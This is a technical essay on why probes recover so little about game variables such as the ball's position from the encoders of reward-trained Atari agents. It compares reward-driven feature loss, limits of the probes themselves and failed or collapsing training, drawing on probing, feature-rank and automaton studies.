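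Pong, the most important game here, is an exception. The agent reached the maximum score of 21, and its features kept 99 per cent of the performance of full training on reward and 91 per cent on misplaced frames. A decoder can find a misplaced frame only if the features change in a regular way as the game progresses, so these features must have reflected some of the movement on the screen. The features did worse on actions, where they kept 56 per cent. Full training scored 34.9 per cent on frames from random play, so 56 per cent of that would be about 19.5 per cent, barely above the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing.

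The study doesn't include an untrained encoder for comparison, so it can't show whether training on reward removed information from the features or just failed to add any.

Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, came closer to the AtariARI test by using true state variables. They trained two agents to make a simulated cheetah run, using only camera images. Both used soft actor-critic (SAC), another method that trains a policy together with value estimates. One agent learned from reward alone, while the other also trained its encoder as part of an autoencoder to reconstruct the images.

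The researchers then froze both encoders and fitted linear maps from the features to the cheetah's 17 state variables (8 positions and 9 velocities). In plots, the predictions followed the true values closely for the agent with the autoencoder, and much less well for the agent trained by reward alone. The comparison has no error figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

SAC's policy and value networks have several layers, so the limit on gradient directions derived above doesn't apply to them. If reward caused the poor readability, linear heads can't be the only reason.

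However, the agent trained by reward alone was also much worse at the task. SAC scored 366 from images and 836 when given the state variables directly. The version with the autoencoder did about as well as two methods that learn to predict the environment, which scored 701 and 830. The variables may have been hard to recover from the weaker agent's encoder because the agent had learned little, rather than because reward favours features that leave them out.

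Yarats and colleagues also tried training the encoder to predict the state variables while the agent learned from reward. This helped less than they expected, and it made the agent worse at a task where it catches a ball in a cup. Making an encoder capture the state therefore does not reliably improve an agent, which fits the view that reward provides little pressure to capture it.

### Encoders trained to predict the screen

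If training on reward causes encoders to leave out the variables, networks trained on the frames instead should keep more of them. The two world models Zhang probed in 2026, IRIS and DIAMOND, fit this expectation. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and trains a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the symbols that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

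Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear regression probes at every layer. In Pong, the linear scores of 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball's position come from each model's best layer. Small neural networks used as probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.995 and 0.99, so the linear probes recovered almost all the same information.

The Breakout results are less impressive but come with useful controls.

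| Breakout variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball x | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 | −1.21 |
| Ball y | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Paddle x | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.14 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.18 |

A negative R² means that the probe did worse than it would by always predicting the variable's average. A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so the high values for those two are weak evidence of what the world models learned. The ball is a better test because a probe can read it from both trained models but not from the pixels or an untrained model.

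In IRIS, the ball's x position could already be read from the part that compresses the frame with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. The position was therefore readable mostly because the model learned to compress and reconstruct single frames, rather than because it learned to predict later ones.

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses this information. Shifting the network's internal activations in the direction a probe found changed its predictions, and larger shifts changed them more. The paper doesn't report the same test for random directions, which might also disturb the predictions, so this is weaker evidence than the probe results.

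These scores can't be compared directly with the PPO encoder's 0.09 in Pong, because R² gives credit for near misses, while the F1 used in 2019 requires the exact value. The world models are also different networks with smaller input frames. The other encoders in the 2019 study are a fairer comparison. In Pong, next-frame prediction gave an F1 of 0.67, not far below ST-DIM's 0.79, but the variational autoencoder reached only 0.24. Although this is still better than the PPO encoder, it shows that training on frames doesn't guarantee that the variables can be read from the encoder.

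### The variables that Pong requires

The main objection to this view is that the PPO encoder in Pong scored lower than the view predicts. If reward left out only the variables the agent could do without, the ball and the agent's own paddle should still be readable from the encoder. But the published average limits how readable they could have been.

Pong's mean score across its four categories is 0.09, so no category can score above 0.36, or 0.38 after allowing for rounding. A category could reach this limit only if the other three scored zero.

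In Pong, the PPO encoder's best category was less readable than the supervised encoder's worst. The supervised encoder's mean was 0.87, and since no category can score above 1, its worst must have scored at least 0.46, even after allowing for rounding.

The limit is looser for the ball's individual coordinates, because the ball's category score is an average over two of them. One coordinate could have scored as high as 0.76, but only if the other coordinate and all remaining variables scored zero.

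These scores are much lower than one would expect if the encoder had dropped only the irrelevant variables. If it had lost the opponent's paddle and both scores completely but kept the ball and the player's paddle at 0.8 each, its mean would have been 0.40, more than four times the actual figure. The same problem arises in Boxing, where both boxers' positions matter because a boxer has to get close to the opponent to land a punch, but the same limit of 0.38 applies to each position.

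A defender of the view can argue that the encoder needs to preserve only enough information to choose the best action. In Pong, the policy head may need only the height of the ball relative to the paddle. If the agent wins every point, the value head may need little more than the time until the next one. Features that encode only these two quantities would support excellent play, but every labelled position would be hard to decode from them. In Boxing, the distance between the boxers could play the same role.

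But this changes the explanation, because the positions of the ball and the paddle would then be relevant. The encoder would use both but pass on only a combination of them. AtariARI has no labels for such combinations, but they can be calculated from its position labels. If a probe could predict the difference in height between ball and paddle from a Pong agent's features, but neither height separately, that would support this version of the view. If it couldn't predict the difference either, the agent's perfect record in Pong would need another explanation.

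## The view that the probe misses what the encoder holds

A second explanation is that the trained encoders contain the game variables, but the linear probe fails to recover them. Accurate predictions on unseen frames show that the features contain information about a variable, but poor predictions do not show that the information is absent, because a different probe might find it.

The mutual information between a variable Y and the features Z is I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). H(Y) is the variable's entropy, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of the features. On new frames, no probe can have an average cross-entropy below H(Y|Z), so

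I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's cross-entropy).

A probe gives a lower bound on how much information the features hold about a game variable. A better probe can raise this bound, but no probe can show that the features contain nothing more. Anand and colleagues trained their probes to minimise cross-entropy but published F1 scores, from which the bound can't be calculated in bits.

The probes could have missed information in the encoder for four reasons. They get credit only for exact values, can only take weighted sums of the features, and read a single layer. Their training may also end before the weights are large enough to use features that vary little.

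### Near misses count as errors

Tupper and Neshatian (2020) point out in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari* that a 256-way classifier treats an error of one pixel the same as an error of 100. This matters most for positions, where a slightly wrong value may be almost as useful to an agent as the exact one.

Suppose an encoder stores the ball's height with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 pixels. A probe that rounds the stored number to the nearest pixel is exactly right only when the error is below half a pixel, which happens about 20 per cent of the time. If the ball's true heights have a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the same predictions have an R² of 1 − 2²/40², or about 0.997. The table shows other sizes of error.

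| Standard deviation of the error | Exact hits | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 68% | 0.9998 |
| 1 pixel | 38% | 0.999 |
| 2 pixels | 20% | 0.997 |
| 4.4 pixels | 9% | 0.988 |
| 10 pixels | 4% | 0.94 |

When all heights are about equally common, the F1 score is close to the share of values predicted exactly. An encoder that stored every Pong variable with an error of 4.4 units would therefore score about 0.09, the PPO encoder's actual result, even though a regression probe would recover the positions almost perfectly.

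Measuring the information in bits gives a less extreme result than either score. About 140 equally common heights have a standard deviation of 40 and an entropy of 7.1 bits. An error of 2 pixels leaves about 3 bits of uncertainty, so the features contain a little over 4 of the 7.1 bits.

Indirect evidence from Pong suggests, but doesn't prove, that an encoder with an F1 near 0.1 can still hold good approximate positions. The random encoder had an F1 of 0.10 on Pong in the 2019 study. Yet Norton reports that five Pong agents with frozen random encoders all finished with scores between 16 and 20, so the encoders' outputs must have contained enough information about the ball and the paddle to play well. The comparison is loose, because Norton's encoders received four frames at a time and produced 3,136 numbers instead of 256, and the trained layers after them could also use nonlinear codes.

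A linear classifier can in principle read an exact position from a single number. Suppose the features contain a number z equal to the ball's height. Give the output for each value k a weight of 2k and a bias of −k². The output is then

2kz − k² = z² − (z − k)².

The term z² is the same for every k, so the highest output belongs to the value nearest to z. If z is 100, the output for 100 is 10,000 and the outputs for 99 and 101 are both 9,999. Small errors in the learned weights can therefore move the probe's guess to a neighbouring value. If a probe fails to read such a number, the cause is either the number's precision or the probe's training.

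The classifier is harder to train than a regression probe. With 256 features, it has 65,792 weights and biases per variable, compared with 257 for linear regression. If the ball has 140 equally common heights, the 35,000 training frames contain about 250 examples of each, and the classifier treats neighbouring heights as unrelated classes. Even the supervised encoder, which was trained on the labels, averaged only 0.65 for small objects on the PPO agents' frames.

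A classifier can sometimes do better than linear regression. For example, an encoder could store a position as a point on a circle, using cos θ and sin θ as two features, where θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees across the screen. If θₖ is the angle for position k, the classifier's output for k can be cos θₖ cos θ + sin θₖ sin θ. This equals cos(θ − θₖ), so the output is highest for the true position. The best linear regression on the same two features has an R² of only about 0.61.

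Requiring exact answers can't explain low scores for every type of variable either. Tupper and Neshatian judge that about three quarters of the AtariARI variables are numerical and better suited to regression. For the rest, such as a room number, no wrong answer is closer than another. The simplest test would be to keep the 2019 classifiers but count a guess as correct if it falls within a few pixels of the true position. If the PPO encoders had stored approximate positions, their scores would rise steeply as the tolerance increased.

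### Variables stored in a nonlinear form

Features can also determine a variable exactly even when no weighted sum of them equals it. Suppose one feature is the paddle's height, measured from the middle of the screen, with its sign reversed whenever the ball is in the left half. A second feature is −1 when the ball is in the left half and +1 otherwise, so multiplying the two gives the height. A linear classifier can learn to predict the height when the ball is in one half, but the same weights then give wrong answers for almost every frame with the ball in the other half. A small neural network could learn to multiply the two features.

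Zhang found a real case of this in DIAMOND, one of the two world models. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's x position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 0.91. But in Pong, a linear probe for the ball reached 0.95 at the same layer. Whether a network stores a position linearly can therefore depend on the game as well as the network.

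Tupper and Neshatian changed the 2019 test to allow for inexact values and nonlinear codes. They used regression probes scored by R² for positions and kept classifiers scored by F1 for the other categories. They also gave every probe a hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), as wide as the features.

They applied these probes to three types of autoencoder in Asteroids, Boxing, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, with between 10 and 100 features per frame. PPO agents collected the frames, but the researchers did not probe the agents' own encoders, so the results show how the probing method behaves rather than what reward-trained encoders contain.

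The best evidence that a probe can miss information comes from Boxing. All the autoencoders redrew both boxers in the right places, so their features must have contained the boxers' positions. Yet the R² for those positions was at most about 0.6. If the positions had a standard deviation of 40 pixels, an R² of 0.6 would mean a typical error of about 25 pixels. Tupper and Neshatian suggest that the autoencoders had compressed the information so much that even a nonlinear probe couldn't extract it. In Pong, an autoencoder with only 10 features still drew the ball fairly clearly, although its probe scores had dropped sharply.

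The researchers made these comparisons by eye from redrawn frames, so they can't say how many pixels off the boxers were. Because they didn't also train linear probes on the same features, their results don't show how much the hidden layer helped. The missing test for the 2019 agents is to train a linear probe and a nonlinear one on the same PPO features and compare both with probes of a random encoder.

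### When a probe learns the task itself

A nonlinear probe that scored well on PPO features would not show that the encoder had extracted the variables, because the probe could have extracted them itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The raw Atari frame, for example, contains almost every labelled variable, and the supervised encoder and its probe together work like one large probe that reads them from the frame.

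Hewitt and Liang used the language model ELMo to test how much probes can learn by themselves. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only do well on the control task by memorising these assignments. They call the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks selectivity.

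| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control task. A small gain from a more powerful probe may therefore come from the probe's own capacity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed accuracy on the real task.

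Control tasks are still a common check on probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, describes them as a baseline. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

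Hewitt and Liang's control would be useless for the 2019 classifiers. Giving every ball position a random new label only renames the categories, which the classifier treats as unordered, so the control score would match the real one. The control would work for regression, because a straight line can't fit random numbers assigned to neighbouring positions, but a large network can memorise them.

Zhang shuffled the labels across frames, which gave R² values of about −0.5 in Breakout. Shuffling is a useful check for errors in the test, but it doesn't measure the probe's power, because no probe can predict a shuffled label for a new frame. A random encoder with the same architecture is a better control for Atari encoders. If a nonlinear probe raised the scores of PPO and random encoders equally, the gain would be weak evidence about what PPO had learned.

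### Which layer the probe reads

The 2019 probes read the last layer shared by the policy and value heads. Both heads are linear, so the encoder has to finish every nonlinear calculation by that layer. If the layer keeps only the ball's height relative to the paddle, for example, the separate heights could still be readable from the earlier convolutional grid.

Norton's Pong agents show how much of its input a layer can discard. Their random encoders were never trained, and each passed 3,136 numbers to the first trained layer, which had 64 ReLU units. One agent finished with a score of +18.8, although only three of those units were still active. A linear probe of that layer could not have recovered more than three independent quantities, while a probe of the encoder's output would have had all 3,136 numbers as input.

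The 2019 encoders probably did not lose this much at the last step. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Pong agents with trained encoders kept 58 to 64 of the 64 units active. In the later work, subtracting the average screen from every frame left 59 to 63 units active even with a frozen encoder. The game itself therefore doesn't limit the layer to a few active units.

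Earlier layers aren't always easier to probe. In DIAMOND, linear probes for the ball in Breakout had an R² as low as −1.45 in the early layers and did best, at 0.81, in the middle of the network. The type of layer can matter too, because a probe of one part of an agent might miss variables held in another. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measured how strongly a Breakout agent's activations correlated with the ball's velocity and the number of bricks destroyed. It concluded that the agent's recurrent part, which carries information from one step to the next, concentrated on hidden variables such as velocity.

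No layer-by-layer probing results seem to exist for reward-trained Atari encoders. The closest examples use Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained separate probes on each of an agent's three layers. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) used linear probes to predict the agent's own value estimate, with R² between 0.977 and 0.997 depending on the layer.

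Researchers could test how the choice of layer affected the 2019 result by probing the convolutional grid as well as the 256 features. The grid has 3,456 numbers, so a linear classifier would have about 885,000 weights per variable and could overfit the 35,000 frames. Researchers should therefore compare each layer with the same layer of a random encoder. Hewitt and Liang's results show why accuracy alone is not enough to compare layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

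### Features that vary little

A variable can be linearly readable but still hard for a probe to learn. Suppose the features change only a hundredth as much when the ball moves as when the expected reward changes. The probe then needs much larger weights to produce clearly different outputs for different ball positions.

The 2019 training may not have allowed for this. Anand and colleagues trained their probes with a learning rate of 0.0003 on batches of 64 frames, so one pass through the data took about 547 steps. Tupper and Neshatian, who say they followed the same procedure, used the Adam optimiser for at most 100 passes and stopped earlier if the validation loss had not improved for 15 passes. Norton explains that a single Adam step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate. If the 2019 probes had the same 100-pass limit, no weight could have moved by more than about 16.

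Suppose the ball's position is spread evenly over all 256 features, along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each weight then has to be about 31, almost twice the limit, for one of the probe's outputs to change by 5 when the position changes by one standard deviation. With early stopping, the actual limit could be much lower.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a set of probes should not depend on how the features are scaled or rotated. Linear probes meet this requirement as long as their weights can take any value. If the features shrink by a factor of 100, the weights can grow by the same factor. Early stopping and penalties on large weights both break this symmetry.

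In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted regression probes to an untrained image network, using pictures with known object positions. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the probe recovered people's positions with an R² of 0.41 and animals' positions with 0.17. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the network's score rose to 0.66. They explain that the fixed penalty is harsher on random features because those vary less.

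The same study trained small networks to output two known variables. A probe could recover the variables perfectly with or without a penalty on the output layer's weights. But the variables accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the features with the penalty and only 78 per cent without it. Training a network to output a variable therefore doesn't guarantee that the variable dominates its features. In a PPO encoder, which isn't trained to output positions, the positions could account for much less of the variation.

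A positive control could show whether poor probe training was a problem in 2019. Researchers could sort the agent's value estimates into 256 bins and train a classifier to predict the bin from the agent's 256 features, using the same frames and schedule. Each value estimate is an exact weighted sum of those features, so a low score would reveal the limits of the training. Researchers could also rescale the features so that every direction varies equally, then retrain the probes. If the positions had been in directions with little variation, the PPO scores should rise.

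### Why the limits might affect PPO encoders more

The main objection to all four points is that the 2019 study used the same kind of probe on every encoder. On the PPO agents' frames, ST-DIM averaged 0.62 and the supervised encoder 0.78, compared with 0.27 for PPO. The probe's limits can explain these gaps only if they lowered the PPO encoders' scores more than the others'.

There is good reason to expect ST-DIM's encoder to store object positions linearly, because its bilinear loss rewards linearly predictable features and objects usually move smoothly. PPO's linear heads don't push its encoder to store positions this way.

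ST-DIM's training also rewards more precision. Picking the right frame out of 64 candidates takes up to 6 bits, and ST-DIM does this for every patch of the screen. Choosing one of Pong's six actions takes at most 2.6 bits per decision. Estimating the value can require more, but in Pong a small error in the ball's position usually changes the expected return very little. The supervised encoder has an even greater advantage because it is trained to predict the same values as the probe.

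This view has more difficulty explaining the random encoder's result. That encoder had no training to make variables linear or precise, yet the same probes gave it an average of 0.38. For the probe to be the whole explanation, PPO training would have to start with fairly readable features and make the same information harder to read. This could happen if training greatly increased the variation related to reward, so that positions made up a smaller share of the total, or if it replaced linear codes with nonlinear ones. No published measurement shows that either happened in the 2019 agents.

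### The coarse-position hypothesis

The most specific explanation of how a good agent could have a low probe score is that the probe tests for exact values the agent doesn't need. An agent may need to know roughly where the ball is, but not the exact pixel, because its paddle is several pixels tall.

If an encoder sorts the ball's height into bands of 8 rows, the middle of the ball's band is never more than about 4 rows from the ball. An agent with a paddle 16 rows tall can aim the paddle's centre there and return every ball, provided it can place the paddle to within about 4 rows. A probe given only the band cannot distinguish between the eight heights in it, so its accuracy is 12.5 per cent if they are equally common.

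Its F1 score is even lower. If the probe always guesses the same height within a band, that height has a precision of 1/8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.22. The other seven heights score zero, so the weighted average is below 0.03. The same encoder's R² would be about 0.997 if the heights have a standard deviation of 40. In this example, the encoder of an agent that never misses has a lower F1 than the PPO encoder's 0.09 in Pong.

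This would also help answer the objection that no Pong category could have scored above about 0.36. That limit rules out an encoder that stores the exact positions of the ball and paddle, but not one that stores them to within a few pixels. On this reading, an encoder trained on reward still stores the variables, but imprecisely.

Results from other agents show that coarse positions can support strong play. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) describes shrunken frames as the standard input. Shrinking the frames blurs neighbouring rows and columns together, but agents still reach high scores. The blurred frames may, however, preserve some information about exact position.

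*Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (2017) is also consistent with this. It observed a deep Q-network during one game of Pong and searched for a short program that reproduced its paddle movements. One good solution moved the paddle to reduce its vertical distance from the ball. A slightly better one gave the paddle's position a little more weight than the ball's, which damped the movement. An agent that followed the resulting program averaged 11.1 points over 100 games. Such a rule tolerates small errors in the distance, although the gap between 11.1 and the maximum of 21 suggests that perfect play takes more than following the ball.

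If the hypothesis is right, encoders should keep more precise positions in tasks that demand them. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) provides a partial test, because its agents have to put image tiles in the right order, and a tile even one square off is in the wrong place. The researchers trained linear probes on the encoders of PPO and SAC agents. A version of SAC that learns from randomly altered images had a probe accuracy of 98.66 per cent in one setting. Agents with higher probe accuracy tended to need fewer training steps to reach 80 per cent success (r = −0.81).

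These results show that encoders can keep exact positions when the task depends on them, but not that Atari encoders keep approximate ones. A sliding puzzle also has only a few possible squares, so identifying the exact square is much easier than identifying an exact pixel.

The Q*bert results in the 2019 data are similarly suggestive. The game's characters hop between the cubes of a pyramid, so they spend much of their time in a few places, and knowing the cube may be enough to predict the exact position. The PPO encoder recovered 47 per cent of the headroom in Q*bert, its largest share outside Tennis. This fits the hypothesis, but Q*bert differs from the other games in many other ways.

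Breakout gives this view less support. Most of its labels record whether a block is present, so a prediction can't be nearly right, yet the PPO encoder scored 0.23 overall against 0.34 for the random encoder. Without a breakdown by category, it is impossible to tell how much of that gap came from the block labels.

Regression probes on a Pong agent's 256 features would test whether the encoder stores coarse positions or only the ball's height relative to the paddle. The probes should recover the ball's height and the paddle's height separately with a high R² only if the features contain coarse positions.

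## The view that the agents were badly trained

A third explanation is that training on reward can make an encoder capture the game variables, but the 2019 training did not. Some agents may never have learned to play, and others may have developed useful features and then lost them. On this view, neither PPO's objective nor the linear probe is the main cause of the low scores. If this is right, the agents that learned least should have the lowest probe scores, and better training should raise both reward and probe scores.

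### Games in which the agents learned nothing

Four of the 22 agents finished without any points. Anand and colleagues give mean scores of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture, and −10 in Private Eye. An agent that never earns a reward can't learn which actions are good, so its encoder is weak evidence about what successful training does. The table shows the mean F1 scores with and without these games. The last column also excludes Tennis, where the agent lost on average.

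| | All 22 games | Without the four | Without the four and Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO encoder | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Random encoder | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ST-DIM | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Random encoder's lead over PPO | 0.115 | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| ST-DIM's lead over PPO | 0.350 | 0.299 | 0.317 |

Removing the four games cuts the random encoder's lead roughly in half but ST-DIM's by only about a seventh. Failed training in these games could therefore explain much of the random encoder's lead but little of ST-DIM's.

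Even the halving depends on including Tennis, where the PPO encoder's large advantage offsets its shortfalls in other games. Without Tennis, removing the four unrewarded games reduces the random encoder's average lead by about a third, from 0.140 to 0.090. The median lead, which is less sensitive to a single unusual game, falls only from 0.115 to 0.095. The PPO encoder still scores below the random encoder in 16 of the remaining 18 games, so the unrewarded games explain only part of its average shortfall.

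Those four encoders were nevertheless much worse than the rest. On average, they recovered 5 per cent of the headroom, while the random encoder recovered 53 per cent in the same games. In the other 18 games, the trained encoders averaged 28 per cent and the random encoder 37 per cent. As this view predicts, the probe could recover almost nothing from the encoders of agents that had earned nothing.

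### How an encoder can lose its features

An agent that has never received a reward can predict its future reward perfectly by outputting zero for every frame. The prediction error is the same whether its features are informative and the last layer's weights are zero, or its features have shrunk to zero.

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied Atari agents that learn action values. They recorded the agents' features for 5,000 frames at several points in training and counted the directions in which the features exceeded a minimum size. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, this number tended to fall during training, and some agents' features collapsed almost completely. The number did not consistently decline in Pong, where rewards are frequent.

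Poor features seem to have partly caused poor play. When Lyle and colleagues added a training loss that kept some functions of the features near their initial values, agents scored much better in Montezuma's Revenge, even though their method of exploring was no better. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one agent's features collapsed early, and it learned to play only after they had recovered. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also reports that agents can recover from such a collapse, but that their policies don't improve until then.

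PPO has a different loss, so these results might not apply to the 2019 agents. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, carried out a similar study on PPO. They collected the features of N frames in a table with one row per frame and one column per feature, and calculated its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Their feature rank is the smallest k for which

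(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99,

where D is the number of features. If every frame's features are multiples of a single pattern, the rank is 1. If the features extend equally in 100 directions, it is 100.

Researchers trained agents on six Atari games for 100 million frames, with five runs for each of three settings. The policy network's feature rank eventually declined in five games, and performance collapsed in three. Making more passes through each batch of experience made the decline start earlier. Q\*bert was the only game without this decline, apart from one run that failed from the start.

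In a full collapse, nearly all the units in the last hidden layer are dead. A rectified linear unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and it is dead if this happens for every frame. A dead unit receives no gradient through its output and contributes nothing to a probe. If all the units are dead, the features are the same for every frame, so a probe can do no better than the majority classifier. The agent also chooses its actions with the same probabilities whatever is on the screen.

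PPO's limit on policy changes can fail to prevent this because it treats each frame separately. For each frame in a batch, PPO stops rewarding further change once the probability of the chosen action has moved by a set proportion, 10 per cent in these Atari runs. Moalla and colleagues give an example with two frames and a single feature, whose value is three times as large in the second frame. Raising an action's probability in the first frame also raises it faster in the second. The second frame reaches its limit first, but updates from the first frame keep raising the action's probability in both. A low feature rank makes this interference more common, and the resulting large policy changes can damage the features further.

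These results fit the four unrewarded games well. The 2019 agents used one encoder for both the policy and the value estimate. Moalla and colleagues normally used separate networks but also tested a shared one. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing made the policy's features collapse completely, because the value loss damaged them. In two games with frequent rewards, sharing mostly helped and prevented the worst failures. To check that reward made the difference, the researchers hid 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, one of those two games, and sharing became harmful there too.

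Q\*bert is another suggestive match. It was the game without a decline in rank, and in 2019 its PPO encoder recovered the largest share of headroom of any game except Tennis. But this is only one game, and the networks differed, since Moalla and colleagues used shrunken, stacked frames and 512 features.

### Rank and readable variables

Feature rank can fall without making game variables unreadable. Pong's six labelled variables need only six directions, so an encoder could lose most of its rank and still keep all of them. The 99 per cent threshold also leaves out directions that a well-trained probe could use. Moalla and colleagues place the danger zone for Atari at ranks below ten. They didn't probe for game variables, so it isn't known how much a moderate decline in rank would lower a probe's F1 score.

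Later studies support a link between rank and performance but disagree about what it means. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an agent that learned several Atari games at once performed worse as the rank of its features fell. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such measures also rise when a PPO agent learns its task. Low rank could therefore result from a failure to learn as well as cause it.

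The effect can also be temporary. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard agent playing a simplified version of Breakout took about 40 million steps to reach the feature rank that the paper's method reached very early. The paper says its experiments can't establish whether the higher rank caused the better play. Fifty million steps may therefore have been too few for the 2019 encoders in some games, although Moalla and colleagues' results suggest that longer training can make features worse.

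Moalla and colleagues describe the collapse in PPO as unrecoverable, because the network also loses its ability to learn new outputs. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for soft actor-critic on simulated robots. In 204 of its 234 runs, the rank of the network that estimates value was highest before any training, so a drop below the untrained level is common there and not always a sign of failure.

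*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as the random variation in a PPO agent's actions shrinks to zero, the curvature of the loss becomes concentrated in at most as many directions as the batch size times the number of action dimensions. This result concerns how the loss responds to changes in the weights rather than how many directions the features use, so it doesn't directly explain the probe scores.

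### Reward and state measured on the same runs

None of these studies shows whether better training makes a known state easier to read. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this on small artificial tasks where the best possible reward is known exactly. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. The agent sees the symbols but not the state. At each step it chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The reward is 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 if it doesn't.

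In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent has to finish on even. An agent that knows the state can always win if it chooses the last symbol, but wins only half the time if the environment chooses it, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible rate. Allchin reports all rewards on this scale, where 1 is optimal.

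After training, Allchin fits a linear probe that predicts the machine's state from the network's features. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. When Allchin trained the same recurrent network on the correct states, it predicted them with an accuracy of 1.00. So if the network doesn't learn the states when trained on reward, it has failed to learn something it could represent.

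Allchin first compared PPO with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler method that doesn't reuse each batch of experience. The comparison used parity and a mod-3 counter, which treats the symbols as a binary number and tracks its remainder when divided by three.

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod-3: reward | Mod-3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
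| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times the training | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

The mod-3 result best supports the view that poor training can cause poor probe scores. With the same network, reward and probe, more training raised both measurements from near chance to a high level. The probe gap of +0.34 is also close to the +0.36 that Allchin obtained by adding a loss that directly trained the network to predict the state.

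The extra A2C training changed nothing on parity. Allchin suggests that the reward contains too little information about early actions. One random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward no longer depends on the agent's actions before that symbol. When Allchin added a reward at each step for improving the chance of success, the parity probe gap rose to +0.30. An agent can therefore learn this state from reward that arrives at the right time, but running the same training for longer may not be enough.

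Parity and the mod-3 counter are both permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Different states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, so the agent has to keep an exact running record. By contrast, a machine whose state is just the last symbol keeps no information about earlier symbols. To test whether being a permutation automaton predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata with between three and seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton failed the state probe if its agents' probes, on average, closed less than half the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy.

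| | Failed the state probe | State readable, reward below 0.85 | State readable, reward 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other automata (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Most agents without a readable state also played badly. Among the 106 failures, the median reward was 0.48, and only two reached 0.85.

Allchin also tested explanations like those proposed for the Atari encoders. A probe with a hidden layer still failed on 103 of the 106 automata, so a nonlinear code rarely explained the failures. Merging states that had the same value and the same best actions throughout the task changed none of the classifications. The failures therefore don't seem to come from testing for distinctions that the agent could safely ignore, though this check might miss some of them.

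The study also found the opposite case, in which the state is readable but the agent plays badly. In a task where the symbols must end with 1000, the probe gap was +0.62 and the reward only 0.41. The 2019 Tennis agent, which lost on average but had the most readable encoder, may be a similar case. Low reward alone therefore doesn't show that an encoder has failed to learn the state.

These results are only an analogy for Atari. Allchin's agents are small recurrent networks that have to remember a hidden state, whereas the 2019 encoders process one frame at a time and most of their target variables are visible on the screen. In one of Allchin's tasks, a mod-5 counter, an extra symbol that revealed the state in a tenth of the steps raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from +0.14 to +0.38. A Pong agent sees the ball far more often than that, so the difficulty of remembering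 a hidden state can't explain its encoder's low score.

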